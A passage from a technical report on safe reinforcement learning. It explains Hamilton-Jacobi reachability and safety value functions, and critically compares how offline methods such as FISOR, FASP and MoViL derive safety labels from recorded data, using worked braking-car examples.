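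Every viable state has at least one action with $Q_h \le 0$, and that action leads to another viable state. A policy that takes only such actions therefore stays safe forever. Li and colleagues caution in *Safe Score Matching* that this guarantee applies to the exact values, which a learned critic only approximates.

### Why a sum of costs answers a different question

A sum of costs measures total violation, while the safety value measures how bad the worst moment is. Suppose a ship can't avoid coming too close to the shore. On one route it is 10 metres too close for one minute, and on another it is 1 metre too close for 30 minutes. With one cost reading per minute, the first route has the lower total cost (10 instead of 30), but the second has the lower safety value (1 instead of 10).

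Without discounting or estimation error, both measures identify the same viable states, because the total cost is zero only when no violation occurs. But the total is zero in every viable state, so it doesn't show how large the safety margin is. At 20 m/s, a car 41 metres from the wall and one 400 metres away both have a future cost of 0, but their safety values are −1 and −360. A small error in a learned estimate could change the label of the first car but not of the second. To compare a learned cost critic's safe region with FISOR's, Zheng and colleagues counted every value up to 0.001 as zero, because such a critic hardly ever outputs exactly zero.

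Adding penalties to rewards also requires choosing how much a violation counts. Hsu and colleagues tested this with a simulated particle that moves steadily upwards and can steer left or right to reach a target without hitting obstacles. One controller learned from a sum, with a bonus of 1 for reaching the target and a penalty for a collision. The other learned from a worst-over-time objective that also covered the target. The controller trained on the sum worked reasonably well with a penalty of 1, though its paths often passed close to obstacles, and it learned much more slowly with a penalty of 0.1. With two thin obstacles in the way, it failed in the area behind them, while the other controller made mistakes only near one edge of the safe region. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the discount factor was 0.95 for the sum and 0.9999 for the worst-over-time objective.

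### The Hamilton-Jacobi equation

In continuous time, the safety value is the solution of a partial differential equation. Let the state change at the rate $f(s,a,d)$, where $a$ is the controller's action and $d$ is a disturbance, such as wind or a slippery road. For safety up to a final time $T$, Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*, give the equation

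$$0 = \max\Big\{ h(s) - V_h(s,t),\;\; \frac{\partial V_h}{\partial t} + \min_a \max_d \nabla V_h \cdot f(s,a,d) \Big\}, \qquad V_h(s,T) = h(s).$$

The first term keeps the safety value from falling below the current $h$. The second describes how the safety value changes as the state moves under the best action and the worst disturbance. This change is zero while the worst moment is still to come, so a car that acts optimally keeps the same margin. A solver starts at time $T$, where the safety value equals $h$, and works backwards. If the solution converges as $T$ grows, it no longer depends on $t$ and gives the safety value for all future time.

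The car's formula satisfies this equation. With braking $a$ between 0 and 5, the distance falls at rate $v$ and the speed falls at rate $a$, so $V_h = v^2/10 - x$ changes at the rate

$$v - \frac{a\,v}{5}.$$

Under full braking the car loses no safety margin, but when it coasts at 20 m/s it loses 20 metres of margin each second. For many systems the safety value has kinks where no gradient exists, so mathematicians use a generalised solution called a viscosity solution.

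The order of the minimum and maximum gives the disturbance an advantage by letting it depend on the controller's present action, though not on future ones. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, explain that real wind doesn't react to the controller. The assumption is still useful because the guarantee has to cover the worst possible disturbance for whatever the controller does. Suppose a wet road can reduce the car's braking by up to 1 m/s². The worst-case stopping distance rises from 40 to 50 metres, so a car 45 metres from the wall is in a viable state on a dry road but not on the wet one.

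The disturbance can also be another vehicle. In an example from Bansal and colleagues, two aircraft must stay at least five miles apart horizontally. The calculation treats the first as the controller and the second as the disturbance, and finds every state from which the second could force a violation whatever the first does. It also produces a control policy, because the action that achieves the minimum in the equation is the best evasive manoeuvre. Planning for the worst case makes the method overly cautious, since most pilots aren't trying to cause a collision.

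Two requirements make the classical method impractical for most learning problems. The solver needs $f$, the exact effect of every action and disturbance in every state, but a dataset contains only examples of these effects. It also stores the safety value on a grid that covers the state space. With 100 grid values per variable, the car's two variables need 10,000 points. Six variables need $10^{12}$ points, or 8 terabytes at 8 bytes each, and every further variable multiplies this by 100. Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about five continuous variables, and Ganai and colleagues at six. Methods that split a system into smaller parts have handled examples with up to ten variables.

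### The same answer from shrinking sets

A simpler way to find the viable states is to start with every state that breaks no constraint now and repeatedly remove those that can't stay in the set. Wang and Zhang (2026) build on this classical idea in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced the method MoViL. They write the recursion as

$$K_0 = \{s : h(s) \le 0\}, \qquad K_{k+1} = \{s \in K_k : \text{some action leads to a state in } K_k\}.$$

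The set $K_k$ contains the states from which a controller can stay safe for at least the next $k$ steps. Wang and Zhang prove that, under mild continuity conditions, the states that are never removed are exactly the viable ones.

Suppose a car moves along a row of cells towards a wall. At each step it can change its speed by at most 1 cell per step, up to a maximum of 4, and it then moves forward by its new speed. It breaks the constraint if it moves past the last cell before the wall, which is at distance 0. This table gives the smallest distance that each set allows:

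| Speed | $K_0$ | $K_1$ | $K_2$ | $K_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

A car at speed 4 that brakes moves 3 cells and slows to speed 3. To be in $K_1$, it only has to end that step at distance 0 or more, so it needs a distance of at least 3. To be in $K_2$, it has to end the step in $K_1$, which requires a distance of 2 at speed 3, so it needs $3 + 2 = 5$. To be in $K_3$, it has to end the step in $K_2$, which requires a distance of 3 at speed 3, so it needs $3 + 3 = 6$. A fourth round changes nothing, so $K_3$ is the viable set. At speed 4, it requires the full stopping distance, $3 + 2 + 1 = 6$.

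The same recursion works with numbers instead of sets. Starting from $V_0 = h$, each round computes

$$V_{k+1}(s) = \max\{h(s),\, \min_a V_k(s')\},$$

and $K_k$ is the set of states where $V_k \le 0$. For a car at distance 5 and speed 4, successive rounds give −5, −2, 0 and 1. The value becomes positive in the third round, when the state drops out of the set. The final value of 1 means that the car stops one cell too late.

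### The discounted safety update

This update resembles the Bellman update for rewards and needs only observed transitions, but it gives the right values only from the right starting point. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) shows that many wrong value functions also satisfy it. If $h$ never exceeds 20 and a critic's estimate is 20 in every state, the update computes $\max\{h(s), 20\} = 20$ everywhere, so the estimate never changes. A grid solver avoids this by starting from $h$, but a neural network starts from arbitrary values and makes new errors throughout training.

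Akametalu and colleagues solved this by discounting future values. They shifted $h$ so that it was never negative (in this report's sign convention), discounted it and shifted the result back. Without the shift, a discount factor of 0.5 would shrink a safe value of −10 to −5 and then to −2.5, so a wide margin would look narrower the further ahead it was.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, introduced the version that most later work uses. Hsu and colleagues explain its form by treating $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues after each step. With probability $1-\gamma$ the episode ends now, and the worst violation is the present $h(s)$. With probability $\gamma$ it continues, and the worst violation is the larger of $h(s)$ and the best value available from the next state. Weighting the two cases by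 their probabilities gives

$$Q_h(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \max\big\{h(s),\, \min_{a'} Q_h(s',a')\big\}.$$

This update is a contraction, meaning that it brings any two sets of estimates closer together. Suppose two critics differ by at most $\Delta$ for every state and action. Their minimums over $a'$ then also differ by at most $\Delta$, and taking the larger of each minimum and $h(s)$ can't widen the gap. The update then multiplies the result by $\gamma$ and adds $(1-\gamma)h(s)$, which is identical for both critics, so they end up differing by at most $\gamma\Delta$.

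Banach's fixed-point theorem then guarantees a single solution, which repeated updates approach from any starting point (*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, 2026). With $\gamma = 0.99$, an initial error of 100 falls below 1 within 459 updates of every state and action.

However, the solution is no longer the exact safety value. The car at distance 5 and speed 4 has a true safety value of 1. Under full braking, $h$ is −5, −2 and 0 at the first three steps and 1 from then on, so the discounted value is

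$$(1-\gamma)(-5 - 2\gamma) + \gamma^3.$$

This is −0.81 for $\gamma = 0.8$, 0.05 for 0.9, 0.90 for 0.99 and 0.99 for 0.999. The sign is wrong at 0.8, and the value equals 1 only in the limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Discounting can make an unrecoverable state look safe, especially if the violation is far away, but it can't make a viable state look unsafe. This is because the update mixes in the present $h$, which is never higher than the worst $h$ still to come, so the discounted value is never above the true one. By contrast, Hsu and colleagues prove that their update, which covers tasks where the controller must also reach a target, accepts only states from which the controller can succeed, whatever the discount factor.

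Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 makes the values more accurate, but the same initial error of 100 can then take 4,603 updates to fall below 1. The usual compromise is to raise $\gamma$ towards 1 during training, according to *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own method takes the largest $h$ over a random number of recorded steps and only sometimes includes the critic's estimate for the steps after those. Separate parameters control accuracy and stability. On simulated and real humanoid robots, the method located the boundary of the safe set more accurately than one-step updates did, but it evaluates a given policy and doesn't search for the safest one.

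*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) instead redefines the discounted value so that the update is a contraction and the value keeps its exact reachability meaning. Wang and Zhang note that methods with both properties have so far relied on known dynamics when implemented numerically.

Contraction guarantees convergence for a table of values but not for a neural network. Fisac and colleagues checked their results against exact and numerical solutions on small problems, then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, which had no exact solution for comparison. Hsu and colleagues measured the errors of learned values by running the learned policies. On a simulated lunar lander with six state variables, the rate of false successes, where the critic predicted a safe landing but the policy failed,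 was 20%. For a simpler simulated car, the rate was 7 to 8%. They reduced the car's rate to zero by running the policy ahead in an accurate simulator before trusting a prediction, but an offline method usually has no such simulator.

### From safety values to policies

Safety values don't say what a controller should do when several actions are safe or when none is. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which introduced the online method RCRL, gives the controller a different goal in each case. In viable states, the policy maximises reward while keeping its safety value at or below zero. In unrecoverable states, where some violation is certain, it minimises the worst violation. With $V_r^\pi$ for the expected future reward and $K$ for the viable set, the problem is

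$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_s\big[V_r^\pi(s)\,\mathbb{1}(s \in K) - V_h^\pi(s)\,\mathbb{1}(s \notin K)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_h^\pi(s) \le 0 \text{ for all } s \in K.$$

Since $K$ is unknown at the start of training, RCRL learns a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda(s)$ for each state and minimises $-V_r^\pi(s) + \lambda(s)V_h^\pi(s)$. The multiplier settles at a finite value in viable states, where the policy can eventually meet the constraint, so the reward still influences the policy there. In unrecoverable states, it keeps growing until the safety term outweighs the reward.

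RCRL's convergence proof requires the critics to learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest, so that the slower parts are almost fixed while each faster one learns. The proof guarantees a locally optimal policy for problems with finitely many states and actions. Larger problems require approximations, according to the paper. FISOR keeps the same two goals but estimates the viable set first, because Zheng and colleagues consider RCRL's joint training unstable.

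### When outcomes are random

The definitions so far assume that each action has only one outcome. If outcomes are random, averaging safety values can hide danger. Suppose a manoeuvre in fog leads to a state with a safety value of −10 in 99% of cases and 10 in the other 1%. The average is −9.8, which looks very safe, although one attempt in a hundred ends in a violation.

One solution is to treat the randomness as a worst-case disturbance, which requires known bounds on what can happen. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a discounted equation that combines a worst-case disturbance with an average over random next states. Another is to replace the size of the violation with its probability. Ganai and colleagues define $\phi(s)$ as the lowest probability of ever breaking a constraint that any policy can achieve from state $s$:

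$$\phi(s) = \max\big\{\mathbb{1}(h(s) > 0),\; \min_a \mathbb{E}\,[\phi(s')]\big\}.$$

If the good outcome in the fog is completely safe and the bad one always leads to a violation, this manoeuvre has a violation probability of 0.01. Unlike the average, this probability makes the risk visible, but it doesn't measure how serious the violation would be.

This probability is the basis of RESPO, an online method that Ganai and colleagues introduced in 2023. RCRL sorts states into viable and unrecoverable, while RESPO weights the two goals by probability:

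$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_s\big[(1-\phi(s))\,V_r^\pi(s) - \phi(s)\,V_c^\pi(s)\big],$$

with the added constraint that the expected future cost $V_c^\pi(s)$ must be zero with probability $1-\phi(s)$.

RESPO goes back to using a sum of costs because the safety value depends only on the worst violation. Once a violation of 10 is unavoidable, a ship that then stays 5 metres too close to the shore forever has the same safety value as one that returns to open water. The first ship's total cost, however, keeps growing after the second's has stopped. Ganai and colleagues prove that, given enough time, a policy with the lowest total cost gets back to the viable set whenever that is possible.

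Wang and Zhang keep the strict definition of viability in MoViL's theory. A state is viable only if some action leads to another viable state with probability 1, so even a tiny unavoidable risk rules it out. If an engine has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a dangerous failure at every step, whatever the controller does, no state is viable. Over 1,000 steps, the probability of at least one failure is about 63%.

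## How are safety labels computed from a dataset?

A safety value depends on the best possible action at every later step, but a dataset contains only the actions that somebody took. A method that computes labels from data therefore needs a rule for which futures count, and this rule determines what "safe" means:

| Method | Meaning of a "safe" label |
|---|---|
| FISOR (2024) | The safer actions in the records can prevent every later violation |
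| FASP (2025) | In the recording, no violation followed within the next 13 steps |
| MoViL (2026) | The behaviour policy is likely enough to choose an action that leads to another state labelled safe |

### FISOR: the safest recorded actions

FISOR trains two kinds of network on the recorded transitions: $Q_h(s,a)$ for the safety value of an action and $V_h(s)$ for that of a state. In the discounted safety update, Zheng and colleagues replace the minimum over next actions with $V_h(s')$, which they fit by reversed expectile regression. The two losses are

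$$\mathcal{L}_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\big[\,|\omega - \mathbb{1}(u > 0)|\; u^2\,\big], \qquad u = Q_h(s,a) - V_h(s),$$

$$\mathcal{L}_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s') \sim D}\big[(Q_h(s,a) - y)^2\big], \qquad y = \gamma \max\{V_h(s'),\, h(s)\} + (1-\gamma)\,h(s).$$

FISOR sets $\omega = 0.9$, so the first loss weights recorded actions that are safer than the fit nine times as heavily as more dangerous ones. The second loss moves $Q_h$ towards $y$, the target from the discounted safety update, with $\gamma = 0.99$. FISOR trains two $Q_h$ networks and uses the higher of their outputs, which favours overestimating danger over underestimating it. It labels a state viable if $V_h(s) \le 0$ and an action safe if $Q_h(s,a) \le 0$. Keswani and colleagues reuse this procedure in FOCAL.

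Because the losses use single transitions, the labels can combine parts of different recordings. Suppose one driver starts 100 metres from a wall, coasts towards it at 20 m/s and crashes. Nine other drivers, recorded from 50 metres at the same speed, brake and stop in time. Their recordings give the state at 50 metres a low safety value, and the updates pass that value back along the first driver's path. FISOR can then label the state at 100 metres viable, even though the only recording that starts there ends in a crash.

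The labels can't account for actions missing from the data. If every driver in the data brakes at no more than half the car's full strength, they need at least 80 metres to stop from 20 m/s, instead of 40. Even a perfect fit would then label a car travelling at that speed 60 metres from an obstacle as unrecoverable.

FISOR also needs the constraint function $h$, but DSRL supplies only costs. Zheng and colleagues therefore set $h = -1$ in states without a cost and $h = 25$ in states with one. A car 41 metres from the wall and one 400 metres away then have the same $h$, so the safety value no longer measures distance. They chose 25 because FISOR worked best when the average predicted safety value was close to 0. They could monitor this average without running the policy. The value chosen also affects how far ahead FISOR can detect a violation.

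The number matters for nearby dangers too, because an expectile of 0.9 is not a true minimum. Suppose half of the recorded actions in a state keep the car safe for good and have a value of −1, while the other half lead straight to a crash and have a value close to 25. The fit $v$ satisfies

$$0.9\,(v + 1) = 0.1\,(25 - v), \quad \text{so} \quad v = 1.6.$$

FISOR labels this state unrecoverable, although half of the drivers avoided the crash. It would label the state viable only if more than about 74% of the recorded actions were safe. If a violation counted as 1 instead of 25, as in separate imitation experiments by Zheng and colleagues, the fitted value would be −0.8 and FISOR would label the state viable.

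The labels in the example also contradict each other, because the state is labeled "unrecoverable" but its safe actions still have $Q_h = -1$, and a state with a safe action is viable by definition. Keswani and colleagues exclude transitions with this contradiction from policy training.

Zheng and colleagues tried several values of $\omega$ on a small navigation task with two hazards, using 50,000 steps from a trained policy and 50,000 from a random one. Lower values shrank the region that FISOR labelled viable, which they consider acceptable because a smaller region favours safe policies. *V-OCBF* (2025) uses expectile regression to learn a similar safety function from offline data. On a simulated vehicle, its estimated safe region also grew as the weight rose from 0.5 to 0.99.

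Random outcomes can cause the opposite error because the second loss averages over them. An action that has a 1% chance of an immediate violation and is otherwise safe gets a value of about $0.01 \times 25 - 0.99 = -0.74$, which counts as safe. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that disturbances and probabilistic constraints can be difficult for FISOR.

### FASP: what happened next in the recording

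FASP bases its labels on the steps that followed in the data. Tao and colleagues define the feasibility score of a recorded pair as

$$F(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{0 \le t < H} \gamma^t\, c(s_t,a_t) \;\Big|\; s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a\Big],$$

where the later states and actions come from the same recording. The discount factor for the score is 0.95, and a score above 0.5 gives the label "unsafe". If a violation costs 1 and the first one comes $k$ steps later, the score is $0.95^k$. This is 0.51 for 13 steps and 0.49 for 14, so the label is "unsafe" only if a violation follows within 13 steps. Increasing $H$ beyond 14 makes no difference to the labels in this case.

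The definition has practical advantages. A program can compute the score directly from a recording, without a critic whose errors feed back into its own targets. The score also rises gradually before a violation, whereas the recorded cost jumps from 0 to 1. Tao and colleagues illustrate this with AntCircle, where a simulated four-legged robot moves around a circle and incurs a cost when it touches a boundary. On their map of the task, high scores cover a wider area than the costs and change more smoothly, so the score can act as an early warning.

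However, the score depends on what the behaviour policy did next, rather than on what the best policy could do, which determines viability. The two can differ greatly, as the braking car shows. Suppose each step lasts 0.1 seconds, hitting the wall has a cost of 1, and the driver never brakes.

At 20 m/s, the car covers 2 metres per step, so the label is "unsafe" only within 26 metres of the wall. But the car needs 40 metres to stop, so between about 26 and 40 metres a crash is unavoidable even though the label is still "safe".

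At 5 m/s, the label is wrong in the opposite direction. From 6 metres away, the driver hits the wall 12 steps later, which gives a score of $0.95^{12} = 0.54$ and the label "unsafe", even though the car could have stopped in 2.5 metres.

| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Distance within which FASP's label is "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 6.5 m |
| 10 m/s | 10 m | 13 m |
| 13 m/s | 16.9 m | 16.9 m |
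| 20 m/s | 40 m | 26 m |
| 30 m/s | 90 m | 39 m |

For this driver, the warning always comes 1.3 seconds before impact, while the time needed to stop grows with speed. Changing the threshold can't correct both errors. To flag every unrecoverable state at 20 m/s, FASP would have to warn 20 steps ahead, which requires a threshold below $0.95^{20} = 0.36$. At 5 m/s, it would then also flag every car within 10 metres of the wall, four times the distance needed to stop.

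The same state and action can also get a different label with a different driver. A careful driver at 5 m/s and 6 metres who coasts for one more step and then brakes gets a score of 0, while the careless driver gets 0.54 for the same step.

#### Errors in the published formulas

Tao and colleagues also give an update rule for learning the score. In the first version of the paper, from May 2025, the rule is

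$$F(s,a) \leftarrow \max\Big\{c(s,a),\; \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\max_{a'} F(s',a')\big]\Big\}.$$

The paper defines the score under the behaviour policy, so computing it requires an average over that policy's actions. The inner maximum instead gives the score for taking the most dangerous next action at every step. Reachability uses a minimum, which corresponds to taking the safest next action.

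To compare the three, suppose a car coasts for one step, after which half of the drivers brake fully and the other half never brake:

| State | Average over drivers (the definition) | Worst next actions (the published rule) | Best next actions (reachability) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s, 6 m from the wall | 0.27, safe | 0.54, unsafe | 0, safe |
| 20 m/s, 30 m from the wall | 0.41, safe | 0.46, safe | 0.36, safe |

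The first car can easily stop, and only the published rule flags it. The second car is certain to crash, and none of the three rules flags it. Replacing the maximum with a minimum would therefore remove false alarms but not missed dangers, which result from the discount factor and the threshold.

It isn't clear which rule produced the labels in the experiments. Tao and colleagues say they compute the scores while processing the dataset, before training any network, which fits the definition. But their AntCircle map shows scores estimated by bootstrapping, as in the update rule.

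A second error concerns the link between the score and probability. If costs are 0 or 1 and the discount factor approaches 1, $F$ becomes the probability of at least one violation in the next $H$ steps. The probability that all of these steps are safe is then

$$1 - F(s,a) = \Pr\big(c_0 = 0 \text{ and } c_1 = 0 \text{ and} \dots \text{and } c_{H-1} = 0\big).$$

Proposition 1 in the paper replaces this joint probability with the sum of each step's probability of being safe. For the driver who never brakes at 5 m/s and 6 metres, 12 of the next 14 steps are safe, so the sum is 12, but the true probability of staying safe is 0. For a driver who stops in time, the sum is 14 and the true probability is 1.

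*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gong and colleagues, 2023), which introduced RESPO, gives a correct version. It uses the previous section's recursion for the violation probability $\phi(s)$ but replaces the minimum with an average over the policy's own actions. The probability of no violation is one minus the result.

This recursion works because a violation always counts as 1 and a safe state as 0. It would fail for other cost values. If the present cost is 0.5 and the next cost is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the expected largest cost is 0.75 without discounting, but the recursion gives $\max\{0.5, 0.5\} = 0.5$.

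With the discount factor that FASP uses, the score isn't a probability, because a score of 0.54 could mean either a certain crash in 12 steps or a 54% chance of a crash at the current step.

### MoViL: one classifier per step

MoViL is meant to estimate viability itself, using the shrinking sets from the previous section. Wang and Zhang train one yes-or-no classifier for each round of the recursion that produces these sets, so the classifier for round $k$ estimates which states allow at least $k$ more safe steps. They assume that a transition's cost depends only on the state it leads to.

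In round $k$, each recorded transition has the target

$$Y_k = (1 - z)\, b_{k-1}(s').$$

Here $z$ is 1 if the step incurs a cost or ends in a physical failure, and $b_{k-1}(s')$ is 1 if the previous round kept the next state. A recording that reaches its time limit doesn't count as a failure. The targets are 0 or 1 in every round, so unlike discounted values, they don't shrink as the horizon grows.

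Consider again the car on a row of cells, which can change its speed by at most 1 per step. At distance 5 and speed 4, suppose a third of the drivers brake and reach distance 2 at speed 3, while the rest keep their speed and reach distance 1. With perfect classifiers, the targets are:

| Round | Target after braking | Target after keeping speed | Share of positive targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
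| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The state survives two rounds and drops out in the third, exactly as in the original recursion.

A single safe action makes a state viable, so ideally MoViL would keep every state with a positive share. But an estimated share is rarely exactly zero, so MoViL keeps a state only if the estimate is at least $p_{\min} = 0.1$.

#### Calibration

Safe actions can be rare in the data. To make the classifier pay more attention to them, Wang and Zhang give positive targets a weight of $\tau = 0.995$ and negative ones a weight of 0.005. If the true share of positive targets is $p$, the best output for the classifier is no longer $p$ but

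$$\frac{\tau p}{\tau p + (1-\tau)(1-p)}.$$

This multiplies the odds by 199, so a true share of 0.1 gives an output of 0.957, and an output of 0.1 corresponds to a true share of about 0.0006. Comparing raw outputs with 0.1 would therefore keep far too many states.

Calibration converts the output $H_k(s)$ back into an estimated share:

$$\hat p_k(s) = \text{sigmoid}\big(\text{logit}\, H_k(s) - \text{logit}\, \tau + \beta_k\big),$$

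where $\text{logit}\,p = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ and the sigmoid is its inverse. Subtracting $\text{logit}\,\tau$ removes the effect of the weights. The offset $\beta_k$ corrects any remaining overall bias, and Wang and Zhang fit it on recordings that they keep out of the classifier's training. The threshold of 0.1 then has the same meaning in every round.

#### Protecting observed safe runs

A wrongly kept state can still drop out in a later round, but a wrongly removed state can't return, and its removal can cause earlier states to drop out too. MoViL therefore keeps a state in round $k$, regardless of the classifier's output, if a recording continues for at least $k$ steps after that state without a violation.

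Suppose the car is at distance 6 and speed 4, where it can just stop in time, but only one driver in 20 brakes. From round 2 onwards, the share of positive targets is 0.05, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so the threshold would remove this viable state. If the braking driver's recording continues safely for 30 steps, MoViL keeps the state through round 30.

Such a recording proves that $k$ safe steps are possible if each action has only one possible outcome, but the driver may just have been lucky if outcomes are random.

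On eight simulated robot tasks, removing calibration raised the average cost of the resulting policies and left their reward about the same. Removing the protection raised the cost more and also lowered the reward. The threshold affected the results on some tasks. For a drone flying in circles, raising the threshold from 0.005 to 0.2 greatly reduced the cost but also lowered the reward, and at 0.3 the cost rose again.

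#### When to stop

After each round, MoViL computes the share of held-out states that have passed every classifier so far. Training stops when this share has changed very little over several consecutive windows of rounds. In Wang and Zhang's accuracy test, the share could change by at most 0.5 percentage points in each of five consecutive eight-round windows. On benchmark tasks, they required at least 20 rounds and allowed at most 100.

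In the exact recursion, one round without any change proves that the set is final. The practical rule stops training when the change is small, so the set may still be shrinking. For example, a set that kept shrinking by 0.06 percentage points per round would change by only 0.42 points within a window, and training would stop, although another 100 rounds could have removed a further 6 points.

Once the rounds end, two more classifiers learn the same kind of target for state-action pairs, so that MoViL can check individual actions.

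### What MoViL's theorem requires

Wang and Zhang prove that their recursion can recover a set of viable states from data alone. Let $C$ be a set of states that break no constraint now. Suppose that, from every state in $C$, the behaviour policy has at least a probability $\alpha$ of choosing an action that causes no violation and leads to another state in $C$. Theorem 2 then needs three further conditions, along with the mild continuity conditions of the exact recursion:

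- Each action has only one possible outcome.
- In every round, and for every state that the previous round kept, the estimated share of positive targets is at most $\varepsilon_-$ too low and at most $\varepsilon_+$ too high.
- The threshold satisfies $\varepsilon_+ < p_{\min} \le \alpha - \varepsilon_-$.

Under these conditions, the set $\hat K_k$ that MoViL keeps in round $k$ satisfies

$$C \subseteq \hat K_k \subseteq K_k$$

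for every $k$, where $K_k$ is the exact set of states that allow $k$ more safe steps. With enough rounds, the learned set contains all of $C$ and no unrecoverable state. If $C$ is the whole viable set, MoViL recovers it exactly.

The proof considers each round in turn. For a state in $C$, the true share is at least $\alpha$, so the estimate is at least $\alpha - \varepsilon_-$ and the state passes the threshold. For a state outside $K_k$, no action leads safely into the previous set, so the true share is 0. The estimate is then at most $\varepsilon_+$, which is below the threshold, so the state is removed. Protected states can't cause an error because each has a recorded run of $k$ safe steps.

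With a threshold of 0.1 and errors of at most 0.03 in each direction, the behaviour policy would have to choose a suitable action at least 13% of the time in every state of $C$. This is hard to satisfy at the edge of the viable set. For example, a car at 20 m/s and exactly 40 metres from the wall must brake fully at once. If few drivers do, the theorem doesn't guarantee that MoViL will keep the state. Discarding a viable state lowers reward but doesn't reduce safety.

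The condition on outcomes matters more for safety. Suppose every action has an 80% chance of causing a crash and a 20% chance of leading to a safe state. The share of positive targets is 0.2, so MoViL keeps the state, although no driver can avoid the risk. The share would also be 0.2 if one action in five were safe and the rest caused a crash, so the classifier's output doesn't distinguish the two cases.

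Only some of these conditions are open to checking:

| Condition | Can a user check it? |
|---|---|
| One outcome per action | Often in a simulator. In real data, near-identical steps with different outcomes can disprove it, but their absence doesn't prove it |
| Bounded classifier error | Only in part. Held-out data give average errors, but the theorem needs a bound for every state in every round |
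| Enough safe actions in the data | Rarely. The set $C$ is unknown, and with continuous states hardly any state occurs twice, so there is nothing to count |
| Threshold in the right range | Only if the error bounds and $\alpha$ are known |

The third condition is easier to assess when the experimenter designed the behaviour policy and so knows its action probabilities, as in the test Wang and Zhang used to measure the accuracy of their labels.

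### Accuracy on a problem with a known answer

The test uses a Dubins car, a standard simple vehicle model that moves at constant speed and can only steer. The car travels at speed 1, has a minimum turning radius of 1, and must avoid a circular obstacle of radius 0.8. It can't stop, so its state is unrecoverable if it is too close to the obstacle and heading towards it.

The state has only three variables (two for position and one for heading), so Wang and Zhang could use a conventional grid calculation to find the viable set almost exactly and treat the result as the reference. They trained MoViL and FISOR on the same 200,000 recorded steps of 0.1 seconds each. They also included a method from *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* that uses the true dynamics. They compared the labels with the reference on 60,000 states, half spread evenly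 over the area and half close to the obstacle.

The overlap in this table is the number of states that both the method and the reference label as safe, divided by the number that at least one of them labels as safe. All figures are averages over three training runs.

| Method | Overlap | Unrecoverable states called safe | Safe states called unsafe | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoViL | 99.34% | 0.42% | 0.62% | 46 s |
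| FISOR | 94.48% | 0.00% | 5.52% | 84 s |
| Method given the dynamics | 99.07% | 0.21% | 0.91% | 2,985 s |

MoViL came closest to the reference overall and trained about 65 times faster than the method given the dynamics, which followed its original training schedule. But some of MoViL's errors were more serious than FISOR's. MoViL labeled about one unrecoverable state in 240 as safe, and a policy that relies on such a label will crash. All of FISOR's errors were safe states labeled unsafe, which can only make a policy too cautious.

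FISOR's caution more likely comes from the expectile fit than from discounting. The recorded steering was random, so only a small share of the recorded actions close to the obstacle avoided it, and in such states a fit with $\omega = 0.9$ lies well above the minimum. Wang and Zhang attribute the caution to discounting, under which a value of zero doesn't exactly mark the boundary of the viable set. But discounting alone would make FISOR less cautious, because it makes unrecoverable states look safe and never makes recoverable states look unsafe.

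The method that is given the dynamics keeps the sign of the safety value correct by multiplying each future $h$ by a positive factor that shrinks with time. With a factor of 0.99 per step, an $h$ of −1 that is 500 steps ahead becomes −0.0066. Wang and Zhang argue that small network errors could flip the sign of values this small, and that MoViL's yes-or-no targets avoid this problem.

The Dubins car doesn't test that argument, because its unavoidable collisions all happen quickly. A car heading straight for the centre of the obstacle has to start turning at least 0.70 from the edge. If it starts slightly later and turns as hard as it can, it hits the obstacle after about one second, or ten steps, which is about as long as an unavoidable collision can take in this task. This fits MoViL's results, in which average overlap passed 99% in round 8 and levelled off around round 10. The three runs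 stopped after 20 or 23 rounds.

The data were also unusually favourable. Wang and Zhang started many recordings close to the obstacle and drew the steering actions either evenly from the whole range or from its two extremes. At the edge of the viable set, the only safe action is to steer as hard as possible, and these recordings contain many examples. Recordings of ordinary driving would contain few, because most drivers turn long before they have to.

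## How does FASP combine safety labels with pessimistic reward and cost estimates?

FASP uses its safety labels to create extra training examples for the critics. It generates state-action pairs that look dangerous or unlike those in the dataset, then trains the cost critics to output high values for them and the reward critics to output low ones. A policy trained on these critics should avoid such pairs.

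Tao and colleagues train FASP in three stages. First, they compute two numbers for every recorded step: the feasibility score from the previous section and the total cost over the rest of the recording. They then train one network to generate pairs and another to classify them as safe or unsafe. Finally, they hold both networks fixed and train the critics and the policy. The paper is a May 2025 preprint marked as submitted to the IEEE, and no journal version seems to have appeared since.

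*Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) had already introduced much of FASP's design. Its method, CCAC, has the same kind of generator, the same constraint on the cost critic and almost the same proof. FASP's reference list doesn't include the paper. FASP adds the feasibility score, a separate set of out-of-distribution pairs and a penalty on reward. Because the two methods are so similar, CCAC's experiments help to judge parts of FASP that Tao and colleagues didn't test separately.

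### Generating new pairs

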